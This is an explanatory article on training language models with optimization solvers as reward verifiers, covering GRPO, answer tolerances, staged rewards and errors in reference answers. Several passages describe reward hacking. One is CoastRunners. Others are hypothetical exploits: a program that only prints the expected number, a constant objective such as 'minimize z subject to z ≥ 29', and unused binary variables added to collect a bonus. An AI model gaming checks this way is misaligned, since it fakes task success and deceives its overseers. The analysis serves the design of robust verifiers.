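# Optimization solvers and compilers as reward signals for training language models, and how models exploit them

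## Solvers, verifiers and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by using a computer program to score each answer. For a mathematics question, the program may compare the final number with a stored solution. For a coding task, it may compile the answer and run tests. When the task is to express a planning problem in mathematics, the program can be an optimization solver, which is software such as Gurobi, COPT, SCIP or OR-Tools that finds the best solution to a stated problem. Businesses use solvers to run supply chains and energy systems, but someone, usually an expert, has to write the problem in a form the solver can process. Researchers are now training language models to do this.

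Training on these scores "inherits whatever its verifier gets wrong", according to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026). If the verifier accepts wrong answers, a model can learn to earn full reward without solving the problem.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers. The training software draws a prompt from a dataset and samples several answers, called *rollouts*, from the policy. It then runs the *verifier* on each rollout to get a reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with higher rewards more likely. "Verifier" here means the whole scoring system: the solver or compiler, the harness that extracts code from the answer and runs it, and the rule that converts the result into a number.

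A widely used recipe for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt and computes a *group-relative advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to one question, and the verifier gives two a reward of 1 and six a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two accepted answers each get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. The update makes the accepted answers more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and a penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of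 the model. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing about the task from that group.

The formula includes the reward but not the reason the answer received it, so an answer that scored 1 because of a gap in the verifier gets the same +1.73 as a correct one.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. This produced more than five million scored answers, too many for human graders to handle. The model's accuracy on a 2024 high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

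### From human preferences to verifiable rewards

The older approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second neural network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) kept RLHF's objective but replaced the reward model with a function that returns a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. They named this method RLVR and applied it to roughly 30,000 prompts, which were mathematics questions and instructions with checkable constraints. They credited earlier work that had trained models on feedback from running code, and on answer matching for mathematics alone. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward, but this made the results noisier.

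DeepSeek's work followed in January 2025. Its reward for reasoning tasks gave equal weight to a correct result and the required format. For competition programming, a compiler and prepared test cases checked whether the result was correct. The company avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had observed that they are open to reward hacking in large training runs. It still used them for general questions, where no program can check the answer. It limited that use to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer training on preference scores risked the same problem. In May 2025, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) applied RLVR to optimization modeling in *Solver-Informed RL*, with a solver as the verifier. To their knowledge, they were the first to do so.

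The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) credits RLVR with removing both the subjectivity of human comparisons and the cost of collecting them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which lists proof checkers, unit tests, database lookups and game results among the possible verifiers, describes the absence of reward-model error as the key advantage. It leaves one failure mode, in which incorrect answers pass verification. This exception is broader than it sounds, because a deterministic program that wrongly accepts an answer will accept it every time, and a policy that samples millions of answers has many chances to find such an answer.

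### Linear and mixed-integer programs

A *formulation* expresses a problem through variables (the quantities to choose), an objective (the number to maximize or minimize) and constraints (the conditions a solution must meet). In a linear program the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the variables, and the variables can take fractional values. A mixed-integer linear program adds the requirement that some variables be whole numbers, since nobody can buy half a truck. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, give the general form:

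minimize c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and ℓ ≤ x ≤ u, with chosen entries of x whole

Here x is the list of variables, and c lists how much one unit of each adds to the objective. Each row of the matrix A, with the corresponding entry of b, defines a constraint, and ℓ and u are the lower and upper bounds on the variables.

A small example comes from Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, who call their training method OMSO. A golf course moves its guests in golf carts, which carry 4 people each, and pull carts, which carry 1. At most 60% of all the carts can be golf carts. The course has to carry at least 80 guests with as few carts as possible. With x golf carts and y pull carts, the formulation is:

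- Minimize x + y.
- Capacity: 4x + y ≥ 80.
- Share of golf carts: x ≤ 0.6(x + y), which is the same as y ≥ (2/3)x.
- Both x and y are whole numbers, and neither is negative.

The answer is 29 carts: 17 golf carts and 12 pull carts. They carry 68 + 12 = 80 guests, and golf carts make up 58.6% of the fleet. A fleet of 28 can include at most 16 golf carts, because 60% of 28 is 16.8, so with 12 pull carts it carries only 76 guests. Smaller fleets carry even fewer. 29 is the formulation's *objective value* at its best solution.

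A solver reaches the same conclusion by a more general method, branch-and-bound, which Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* explains. It first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting linear program, which is easier. For the golf carts this gives x ≈ 17.14 and y ≈ 11.43, a total of about 28.57, and no whole-number solution can have a lower total. Because 17.14 is not a whole number, the solver splits the problem in two, one part with x ≤ 17 and one with x ≥ 18. The best solution in the first part is 17 golf carts and 12 pull carts, a total of 29. In the second part, 18 golf carts require at least 12 pull carts, a total of 30, so the solver discards it. With nothing left to search, the solver has proved that 29 is optimal. Commercial solvers add many refinements to keep this search small, but the proof still depends on closing the gap between the best solution found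 and the best one still possible.

A solver returns a *status* along with any solution. The most important ones, following Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes*, are these:

| Status | Meaning | Golf-cart case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | The solver found a best solution, within its numerical tolerances | The problem above, with 29 carts |
| Infeasible | No choice of values satisfies every constraint | The course owns only 28 carts |
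| Unbounded | The objective can improve without limit | The task asks for the most carts, not the fewest |
| Infeasible or unbounded | The solver has ruled out a finite optimum but not settled why | The same task, if the solver stops before telling the two apart |
| Time limit | The solver ran out of time, and its best solution so far, if any, may not be optimal | Unlikely at this size, common for large problems |

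The phrase "within its numerical tolerances" is needed because nearly all solvers compute with rounded decimal numbers. Hojny and colleagues point out that such solvers cannot guarantee that rounding errors don't affect their results. Version 10 of SCIP therefore offers an exact mode for mixed-integer linear programs with rational data, and can write a certificate of its steps that a separate program can check. Rounding hardly matters for a problem with two variables.

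### What a solver certifies

Guan and colleagues describe optimization modeling as a chain with four links. It starts with the text of the problem. The policy reasons its way from the text to a formulation, then writes code that builds the formulation and calls the solver, and running the code produces an outcome. For the golf carts, a few lines of Python create two integer variables, add the constraints, call Gurobi and print the objective value if the status is optimal. The result is 29.0. The verifier compares this number with a *reference answer* stored in the dataset, and accepts the rollout if the two differ by no more than a set *tolerance*. (This tolerance belongs to the verifier, and is separate from the numerical tolerances inside the solver.)

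The policy can make mistakes at every step. It may misread a sentence, declare a variable as continuous when it should be an integer, leave a constraint out of the code, or print the wrong quantity. Some of these mistakes stop the program, some change the number it prints, and some do neither.

The solver runs only at the end of the chain. It certifies the best solution to the formulation it receives, but gives no evidence that the formulation matches the text. Gurobi's *What Is MILP?* limits the guarantee to the "stated model", and the company advises users to validate the result against the real operation. SCIP's exact mode does not close this gap, since even a flawless certificate applies only to the formulation the solver was given.

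A clean run with an optimal status is weak evidence that a model formulated the problem correctly. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that, on one set of compositional problems, the solver could solve 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's formulations, but only 0.5% of its formulations were correct. That result is extreme; the survey gives 22.6% correct for Claude Opus before any additional check. The survey attributes only 21–31% of failures to pure coding errors, which a solver's error messages help to fix.

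Chen and colleagues compare the solver's role to that of compilers in programming and the proof assistant Lean in mathematics. Those tools have the same limit. A compiler checks that code obeys the rules of its language, and tests check its behavior on the inputs they include, but code can pass both and still not do what the user asked for. A proof assistant certifies that a proof establishes the formal theorem as written, but the theorem may not express the question the mathematician had in mind. A program verifier proves that code meets its *specification*, a formal statement of what the code must do, but the specification may not capture what people wanted.

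Solvers have one disadvantage compared with proof checkers. In a typical theorem-proving task, the trainer fixes the theorem and the policy writes only the proof, but in optimization modeling the policy writes the formulation that the solver works on. If the verifier checks only the final result, it can distinguish a right formulation from a wrong one only by using the reference answer, which for the golf carts is the single number 29.

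### Accepted errors, rejected correct answers and reward hacking

An *accepted error* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, or a false positive in statistical terms. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs they omit. In the golf-cart problem, the equivalent would be a formulation that violates the problem text but still yields 29.

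The reverse error is a *rejected correct answer* (a false negative), in which the verifier marks a right answer wrong. One cause is a mistake in the dataset. If the dataset wrongly listed 28 as the answer to the golf cart problem, every correct formulation would score zero. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found a surprisingly high error rate in the field's benchmark datasets. A time limit can also cause a correct formulation to be rejected if the solver takes too long.

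The *hacked share* is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose that early in training the verifier accepts 60 of every 100 rollouts, and 15 of those 60 are wrong. The hacked share is 25%, and 45 rollouts are correct. Later the verifier accepts 80, of which 40 are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.60 to 0.80, but the number of correct answers has fallen from 45 to 40 and the hacked share has doubled to 50%. Anyone watching only the reward curve would conclude that training was going well. Moya and colleagues note that the training objective depends only on how often the verifier accepts, so it does not distinguish correct accepted answers from wrong ones.

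The main sign of *reward hacking* is that reward rises while performance on the intended task falls. Researchers also use the term for individual answers that earn reward without doing the task. The behavior is older than RLVR. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route. They had assumed that the score would reflect progress toward finishing the race. Instead, the program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the program scored on average 20% higher than human players.

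The game had counted the points correctly. Circling the lagoon earned more points than racing did, and training reinforced whatever earned points. Calling this behavior "hacking" does not imply that the program intended to cheat.

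## Turning a solver run into a reward

A verifier for optimization modeling has to turn a long answer, part reasoning and part code, into a single number. OMSO, the method of Guan and colleagues, does this in a fairly simple way. It first circulated under the name EVOM, in a version titled *Execution-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Optimization Modeling*. Its harness goes through five steps for every rollout:

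1. It extracts the code. The prompt asks the policy for a block of reasoning, which includes the formulation, and then a block of Python code, each inside its own pair of tags. An answer with any other structure counts as a program that failed to run.
2. It runs the code in a sandbox, a process closed off from the rest of the machine, with limits of 10 seconds and 2 GB of memory.
3. It reads the result. The prompt tells the policy to end its program by printing a fixed sentence with the objective value if there is an optimal solution, and "No Best Solution" otherwise. The harness captures the output and the solver's logs, and reduces them to four items: whether the program ran, the solver status, the objective value and some diagnostics.
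4. It compares the result with the reference answer. If that answer is a number, the status must be optimal and the value must lie within the tolerance. If it is a status, such as infeasible, the two statuses must match.
5. It converts the outcome into a reward.

The time limit is a compromise between fast training and accurate rewards. Each OMSO update uses 64 problems with eight rollouts each, so the harness may have to run 512 programs per update. But a correct formulation that needs 11 seconds gets no more reward than a wrong one. Other papers set longer limits. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows 60 seconds. Its system, OPT-Zero, uses one language model both to invent optimization problems and to solve them. *PEARL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows 120 seconds and 4 GB, and treats time limits as noise in the environment.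 Its policy can run and revise code over several turns before submitting a final program.

### How close is close enough

OMSO accepts a value during training if either its absolute error or its relative error is below 0.0001. Other methods use quite different rules, and the differences grow with the size of the answer:

| Method | Training rule | Accepted error at 29 | Accepted error at 1,000,000 |
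| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OMSO, Guan and colleagues | Absolute or relative error below 0.0001 | 0.0029 | 100 |
| SIRL, Chen and colleagues | Absolute error up to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| PEARL, Lu and colleagues | Absolute error up to 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| OPT-Zero, Jiang and colleagues | Relative error up to 1%, with a floor of 0.00001 | 0.29 | 10,000 |

If the policy omits the requirement that carts be whole numbers, the solver returns 28.57, and all four rules reject it. With 800 guests instead of 80, the right answer is 287 carts and the same mistake gives 285.71. That is an error of about 0.4%, so a 1% tolerance accepts the answer, while the other three rules reject it. A very tight absolute tolerance can reject a correct answer when the value is large, because the solver's rounding error can exceed the tolerance.

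### A binary reward and a group of eight

The OMSO reward is the sum of a format term and an answer term:

reward = format + answer

The format term gives 0.125 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once, and 0.5 if the blocks also follow the required pattern, for a maximum of 1.0. The answer term is 1 if the rollout passes the comparison in step 4 and 0 otherwise, even if its program runs.

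If all eight rollouts for a problem are well formatted and three are correct, those three earn 2 each and the other five earn 1 each.

- The average is (3 × 2 + 5 × 1) ÷ 8 = 1.375.
- The standard deviation is about 0.484.
- Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (2 − 1.375) ÷ 0.484 ≈ +1.29.
- Each wrong rollout gets (1 − 1.375) ÷ 0.484 ≈ −0.77.

The format term has no effect here. Without it the rewards would be 1 and 0 and the average 0.375, but the distances from the average would be the same, and so would the advantages. Any amount that every member of a group receives cancels in this way. (Implementations differ slightly in the divisor. Lu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which would give +1.21 and −0.72.)

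The format term matters only when rollouts in the same group differ in format. Suppose no rollout is correct, but four are well formatted and four have their blocks in the wrong order. Their rewards are 1 and 0.5, respectively, and their advantages are +1 and −1, so the policy learns to order its blocks even though the group contains no right answer. This should happen mostly at the start of training, and Guan and colleagues did find that the format reward leveled off early while the answer reward kept rising.

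Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. If the verifier accepts only one rollout in eight, that rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65, twice as much as each of the three above. This helps when the lone success is a real solution but does harm when it is an error the verifier accepted. *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write code for graphics processors, reports this problem from its early experiments. When the model could not produce correct programs, programs that exploited the check were probably the only ones to earn reward, and normalization reinforced them disproportionately.

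### A staged reward

SIRL, the earlier method of Chen and colleagues, gives credit for intermediate achievements as well. Its reward has up to four parts:

- Format: 0.5 if the answer contains the tags for reasoning, formulation and code in the right order.
- Execution: 1 if the code runs.
- Accuracy: 2 if the objective value is within 0.01 of the reference answer.
- Bonus: 1 if the value is right and the formulation uses an advanced modeling technique.

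The first stage of training rewards only format, execution and accuracy, so a correct answer earns 3.5 and a program that runs but gives the wrong value earns 1.5. The second stage adds the bonus, which raises the maximum to 4.5.

To award the bonus, the harness checks the LP file, which lists the variables and constraints the program built, for binary variables, nonlinear expressions or the "Big-M" method, in which a binary variable switches a constraint on or off. In one of the paper's test problems, for example, a factory can make a product on any of four devices, and each device it uses incurs a set-up cost. Device A can make at most 900 units, so a correct formulation includes a constraint like x ≤ 900y, where x is the number of units and y is 0 or 1. This constraint lets the device make units only when y is 1, in which case the objective includes the set-up cost.

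As the appendix defines it, though, the bonus depends on whether a technique is present, not on whether the problem needs it. A policy could earn an extra point by adding an unused binary variable to the golf-cart formulation, which would leave the answer at 29. Chen and colleagues don't report that this happened.

SIRL also differs from OMSO in how it compares rollouts. It samples eight answers per problem, but its learning algorithm, REINFORCE++, normalizes rewards over a mini-batch that can mix problems, rather than within each problem's group. A problem that the policy always solves can therefore produce positive advantages, whereas under GRPO its advantages would be zero.

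### Limiting drift in the formulation and the code

Like GRPO, SIRL penalizes drift from an earlier version of the model. For each token (a word or part of a word), it takes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the earlier one. The penalty is

ρ − log ρ − 1

which is zero if the probability has not changed, about 0.31 if it has doubled and about 0.19 if it has halved. The coefficient on this penalty is 0.005. The unusual feature is that Chen and colleagues apply it only to the tokens of the formulation and the code, and leave the reasoning free. They call this *partial KL*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The idea is that the policy should explore different ways of understanding a problem, but has little to gain from inventing new syntax for Gurobi.

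They tested both this choice and the two-stage reward by training variants of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of problems each variant solved in one attempt on four test sets. NL4OPT consists mainly of simple linear programs, MAMO ComplexLP has undergraduate-level problems, IndustryOR has problems from industrial cases, and OptMATH is the hardest.

| Variant | NL4OPT | MAMO ComplexLP | IndustryOR | OptMATH |
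| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 96.3 | 62.1 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| Penalty on the whole answer | 95.1 | 58.3 | 30.0 | 26.9 |
| No penalty | 92.7 | 57.8 | 29.0 | 27.5 |
| First-stage reward only | 96.7 | 55.0 | 27.0 | 26.9 |
| Second-stage reward only | 92.2 | 58.3 | 28.0 | 31.1 |

Removing the penalty did the most damage to the code. On OptMATH, the share of programs that ran and returned a valid result fell from 88.1% to 72.5%. On the factory problem, the model trained without a penalty wrote the condition "x > 0" inside the objective to add each set-up cost. The idea was sensible, but Gurobi's Python variables don't support that comparison, so the program crashed. With a penalty on the whole answer, programs ran about as often as with the partial penalty, but accuracy was lower, which fits the argument for leaving the reasoning unpenalized.

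The results for the reward are more mixed. Using both stages helped most on MAMO ComplexLP, but training with the bonus from the start was better on OptMATH and worse on the easy NL4OPT problems. This may be because the bonus encouraged binary variables and other complications where a plain linear program would do, although the paper doesn't test this. I would not read much into the smaller gaps. Three points on IndustryOR is three problems out of 100, and the second-stage variant's lead on OptMATH is about four problems out of 193. The table gives one score per variant and doesn't show how much repeating the training would change it.

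### What the two methods achieved

SIRL's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.1% over five test sets, the four above and the easier MAMO EasyLP. Chen and colleagues trained it on 10,000 synthetic problems and took the reference answers from a vote among several model-written solutions. Without this training, the model averaged 37.6% on the same sets in a separate experiment. DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters, scored 61.0%, and the best model of similar size trained on worked examples scored 55.4%. The final version of the paper adds a 32-billion-parameter model that beats DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o3 on most of the test sets.

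OMSO raised the average score of its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 42.3% to 60.5%, using 3,000 problems and their final answers. Guan and colleagues compare this with ORLM, which trains on complete worked solutions, including the reasoning and the code, and reached 59.4% from the same base model. The two results are roughly equal, but OMSO's training data costs much less to produce.

These averages may overstate OMSO's improvement. In a separate experiment by Guan and colleagues on explicit reasoning, the untrained model's scores with a reasoning block average 56.6%. Measured from that baseline, training added about 4 points, not 18. The paper doesn't explain why the two baselines differ. In the same experiment, the trained model's accuracy fell without reasoning, from 31% to 18% on IndustryOR and from 36.2% to 20.4% on MAMO ComplexLP.

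The scores of 62.1% and 60.5% are not comparable. In evaluation, Chen and colleagues count an answer as correct if its relative error is below 0.000001. Guan and colleagues accept an absolute or relative error of up to 0.05, which is 500 times looser than their own training rule. Under the looser rule, 28, 28.57 and 30 would all count as correct answers to the golf-cart problem, so a model could omit the whole-number requirement and still be marked correct. The averages also cover different test sets, since one includes OptMATH and the other OptiBench, and both groups corrected some of the reference answers themselves.

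### Changing the solver

A company may use a different solver from the one in the training harness. In OMSO, switching solvers requires a different solver name in the prompt and a different environment to run the code. The problems, reference answers and reward stay the same. Guan and colleagues tested three ways of making the switch. The averages below are calculated from the individual scores on the same five test sets.

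| Solver at test time | Model | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OR-Tools | Untrained | 38.5% |
| OR-Tools | ORLM, from worked Gurobi solutions | 3.2% |
| OR-Tools | OMSO, trained with Gurobi | 52.6% |
| OR-Tools | OMSO, trained with OR-Tools | 51.9% |
| COPT | Untrained | 0% |
| COPT | After 100 example programs | 56.8% |
| COPT | After the examples and OMSO training | 60.8% |

The model that learned from Gurobi solutions failed almost completely with OR-Tools, while the one that learned from outcomes kept most of its ability. Training directly with OR-Tools was no better on average than training with Gurobi and then switching to OR-Tools.

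An outcome reward teaches the policy nothing about the answer when every attempt in a group fails. This was a problem for COPT, because the untrained model never produced a correct COPT program on any test set. Guan and colleagues therefore translated 100 Gurobi programs into COPT, kept only the translations that gave the right result, and trained on those before starting reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from these examples, and reinforcement learning added about 4 points.

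However, learning from outcomes does not guarantee that a model will transfer to a new solver interface. Lu and colleagues tested the released 7-billion-parameter SIRL model on eight test sets. It averaged 66.8% when writing Gurobi code, as it had in training. With Pyomo, a Python library that can pass a formulation to many solvers, they report an average of 36.8%, although the eight scores in their table average 44.5%. The model solved only 2.7% of the MAMO ComplexLP problems with Pyomo. When they retrained with SIRL's method, using Pyomo and their own problems, the average was 57.2%, so much of the loss probably came from the unfamiliar interface and not from weak modeling. It is unclear why OMSO held up better, because the two tests differ in the target interface, the prompts and the tolerance.

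### What partial credit rewards

A staged reward gives the policy something to learn from when every answer is wrong. Suppose none of eight rollouts is correct, but six run and two crash. OMSO's answer term is zero for all eight. With SIRL's first-stage values, the six that run get 1.5 and the two that crash get 0.5. The group formula then gives them advantages of +0.58 and −1.73, so the policy learns to write programs that run.

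It also learns to repeat six wrong formulations. The execution term rewards any program that runs, so a trivial program that never calls the solver earns as much from it as a nearly correct one. The problem shrinks once correct answers appear. If three rollouts are correct, three run with the wrong value and two crash, the advantages are +1.22, −0.41 and −1.22, so training now discourages the wrong programs that run. Partial credit is therefore most dangerous on problems the policy can't yet solve. Policies have exploited partial credit in Dafny, a language for writing programs with machine-checked proofs.

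OPT-Zero, by Jiang and colleagues, divides the credit more finely. It asks for a declared formulation as well as code and scores them separately. A formulation that fails a check earns between 0.05 and 0.20, depending on how far it got. Code that fails to run earns 0.1, so that the policy never gains by omitting code. A formulation that solves but gives the wrong value earns a larger fixed share. PEARL, by Lu and colleagues, gives less partial credit, with 0.1 for using the tags of a tool call and 0.2 for a final program in the right format, compared with 1.0 for a matching value. Crashes and infeasible results do not change the reward, but the policy sees them as messages during its attempt and can use them to fix its code.

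Another option is to reward answers by how good they are. *NP-Engine* (2025) trains models on problems such as finding routes through a graph, where the policy proposes the solution itself. Besides format and feasibility, it rewards the ratio between the quality of the policy's solution and that of a heuristic program's solution. If the heuristic finds a route of length 100 and the policy finds one of length 110, the ratio is 0.91. This makes sense for routes, because a valid route that is 10% too long is still usable, but it would make little sense for formulations, where a small error in the answer doesn't mean a small error in the formulation. An answer of 28 carts is close to 29 but may come from a missing constraint, while a formulation with one mistyped coefficient may give an answer that is far off and still be easy to repair.

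None of these papers compares a binary reward with a staged one while holding everything else fixed. PEARL beat SIRL's method by 67.9% to 57.2% with the same base model and training problems, but PEARL's policy could also run and revise its code, so the gap is weak evidence about the rewards. On the present evidence, a binary answer term looks like the safer default when the base model already solves a fair share of the problems. The COPT experiment suggests that when the model solves none, a few worked examples can get training started without rewarding wrong answers.

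### Printed numbers and solver objects

OMSO requires the policy's program to print its own result. The policy could exploit this with a one-line program that prints the required sentence and the number 29, with no variables, constraints or call to a solver. This program would earn full reward if the harness infers the solver status from the printed sentence, but would fail if the harness requires evidence from the solver's logs. Guan and colleagues mention both the output and the logs, but don't specify which one determines the status.

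The policy never sees the reference answer, so it would still need to find the number itself. On a small problem, it could work out 29 in its reasoning or write a loop that tries every combination of carts. That might satisfy a golf course that only wanted today's answer, but it wouldn't provide a formulation the course could run again tomorrow with a different number of guests.

Neither Guan and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report a rollout of this kind. There is some evidence that such rollouts were not common in OMSO's training. Code length stayed broadly stable, whereas a widespread shift to one-line programs would have reduced it. Two annotators also checked the constraints and objectives in a sample of 516 problems by hand, and would probably have noticed programs that had none. A small number of such rollouts during training could still have gone unnoticed.

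A harness can avoid relying on printed text by querying the solver object, the data structure in memory that holds the formulation and its solution. Lu and colleagues append a few lines to the policy's program that read the objective value from the Pyomo or Gurobi object, so a program that only prints a number earns nothing for accuracy. Their scorer accepts the best value found so far, even if the solver stopped early without reporting an optimal status. This can give credit to a correct formulation that ran out of time after finding the right answer, but a matching value may not be the optimum of the formulation that produced it. Lu and colleagues call agreement on the objective value a practical proxy and "not a certificate of semantic correctness".

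Jiang and colleagues go further in checking the declared formulation. Their harness builds the model from the policy's stated variables, objective and constraints, and solves it independently of the policy's code. It also checks that the objective depends on the decision variables, which rules out a formulation that minimizes the constant 29. But a policy that has worked out the answer could write "minimize z, subject to z ≥ 29". This passes the check because the objective depends on z, and the solver will correctly return an optimal value of 29, even though nothing in the formulation represents the golf carts.

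## Getting reference answers

The answer term in OMSO and SIRL compares a rollout's value with one stored number. Suppose the dataset lists 28.57 instead of 29 for the golf-cart problem because whoever prepared it forgot that carts come in whole numbers. Of eight rollouts, five correctly return 29 and three make the same mistake and return 28.57. With 29 as the reference, the correct rollouts would get an advantage of +0.77 and the wrong ones −1.29. With 28.57, the wrong rollouts get +1.29 and the correct ones −0.77, so the update reinforces the wrong formulation and discourages the right one.

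A wrong label does more damage when a plausible modeling mistake would produce the same answer than when no rollout reproduces it. If a typing error had turned 29 into 92, all eight rollouts would fail the comparison, and the policy would learn nothing from the answer term for that group.

### Existing programs and published test sets

The easiest way to get reference answers is to run programs that someone has already written. Guan and colleagues took 3,000 problems from OR-Instruct, the synthetic dataset behind ORLM, ran the program supplied with each problem and stored the result. That result can be wrong if the program formulates the problem incorrectly. Ding, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *OR-R1*, put the accuracy of ORLM's synthetic data at around 70% and say that ORLM's own developers pointed out this weakness. If that rate holds for the 3,000 problems, about 900 have a faulty solution,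 though a faulty solution can still produce the right number.

Guan and colleagues also found wrong answers in one of their test sets, MAMO ComplexLP. Some of its problems ask for the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start (the traveling-salesman problem), and the original programs had solved several of these incorrectly. The paper doesn't describe the mistake, but a classic one is to require only that the route enter and leave each city once, which allows several separate loops instead of a single tour. If a training set contained a label computed that way, the policy would get full reward for omitting the constraint that rules out separate loops.

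Two audits show how common errors are in the test sets. Xiao and colleagues had 11 optimization specialists inspect the main test sets, and at least three of them checked each error. For *OptiMind* (2025), a project that trains small language models for optimization modeling, faculty members and doctoral students spent a month on the test sets and went through each one four times.

| Test set | Faulty problems, Xiao and colleagues | Faulty problems, *OptiMind* |
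| --- | --- | --- |
| NL4OPT | At least 26.4% | — |
| MAMO EasyLP | No more than 15% | — |
| MAMO ComplexLP | Over 15% | — |
| IndustryOR | 54% | 50% |
| OptMATH | — | 41% |

The *OptiMind* reviewers found missing data, ambiguous descriptions, confusion over which variables must be whole numbers, wrong solutions and infeasible problems. When a description is ambiguous or lacks data, there may be no single right answer to store.

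Cleaning is also hard to finish. Chen and colleagues described the errors in the test sets as minor and corrected them before evaluating SIRL, but the *OptiMind* reviewers still found five issues in the corrected IndustryOR. The choice of cleaned version can change a model's score considerably. Jiang and colleagues tested a released SIRL model on Xiao and colleagues' cleaned version, which keeps 42 of the 100 IndustryOR problems and 111 of the 211 ComplexLP problems. The model scored 45.2% on IndustryOR and 45.9% on ComplexLP, compared with 33.0% and 62.1% in Chen and colleagues' tests. Jiang and colleagues used a much looser tolerance of 5%, which might help explain the rise on IndustryOR but can't explain the fall on ComplexLP.

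### Voting among ten programs

New problems have no reference program to run. Chen and colleagues built SIRL's training data from 686 textbook cases and 100 industry scenarios. A language model wrote new problems modeled on these, made them harder, and judged whether each was realistic and free of contradictions. It then answered each problem in ten roles, such as "a seasoned operations research scientist". If a program crashed or its formulation was infeasible, the model tried again.

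The simplest way to choose among the ten results is to take the most common value. Chen and colleagues also use the structure of each formulation, which they read from its LP file. They call this *instance-enhanced self-consistency*. Each program gets the score

S = √n(value) + √n(direction) + √n(binary) + √n(integer)

where n(value) is the number of programs, including this one, that reached the same objective value. The other terms count the programs that agree with it on whether to minimize or maximize, on the number of binary variables, and on the number of other integer variables. The general formula gives each term a weight, but Chen and colleagues set all four weights to 1. The value from the highest-scoring program becomes the reference answer.

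Suppose ten programs for the golf-cart problem all minimize their objectives and use no binary variables. The direction and binary terms are then √10 each.

| Programs | Formulation | Value | Integer variables | Score of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Omits the whole-number requirement | 28.57 | 0 | √4 + 2√10 + √4 ≈ 10.32 |
| 3 | Correct | 29 | 2 | √3 + 2√10 + √6 ≈ 10.51 |
| 2 | Omits the 60% limit on golf carts | 20 | 2 | √2 + 2√10 + √6 ≈ 10.19 |
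| 1 | Reads the limit as 40% | 38 | 2 | √1 + 2√10 + √6 ≈ 9.77 |

A vote on value alone would give 28.57. The structural score gives 29, because the programs with other errors still model the problem with two integer variables.

The rule can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose four programs are correct, three omit only the whole-number requirement, and the last three omit it and make various other mistakes. The correct answer, 29, has the most votes on value, but six of the ten programs have no integer variables. The two leading answers swap scores, and 28.57 wins.

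The structural terms helped a little. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over five test sets was 37.6% for a single program, 44.4% for a ten-way vote on value, and 46.3% with structure added. (The 17.0% average improvement in the paper's table is a mean of relative gains, not percentage points.) Most of the gain from adding structure came from OptMATH, where accuracy rose from 9.8% to 16.6%. The gain on NL4OPT and MAMO EasyLP was less than half a point. Even with structure, more than half of the chosen answers were wrong on average. A stronger model would presumably do better, but this experiment doesn't measure the error rate of the 10,000 answers that SIRL trained on.

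A later step may concentrate the remaining errors. To remove easy problems, Chen and colleagues discard any for which a 32-billion-parameter model matches the reference answer in at least eight of ten attempts. A wrong reference answer makes a problem look hard, because correct attempts don't match it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 problems have wrong reference answers, and the filter removes 500 problems, all with correct answers. The error rate then doubles from 10% to 20%. The filter will also remove some problems with wrong answers if the model consistently makes the same mistakes, but these are likely to be a minority when the model is good.

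### Training on the majority answer

Ding and colleagues use voting during reinforcement learning itself, so they don't need stored answers at that stage. They first train an 8-billion-parameter model on up to 3,000 worked solutions from OR-Instruct. Then they give it the test problems without their answers. The policy writes several programs for each problem, and the most common value serves as the reference answer for that group. The reward has three parts:

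- Format: the fraction of six required fields that appear in the answer.
- Code: 1 if the program can call the COPT solver correctly.
- Vote: 1 if the program's value equals the majority value.

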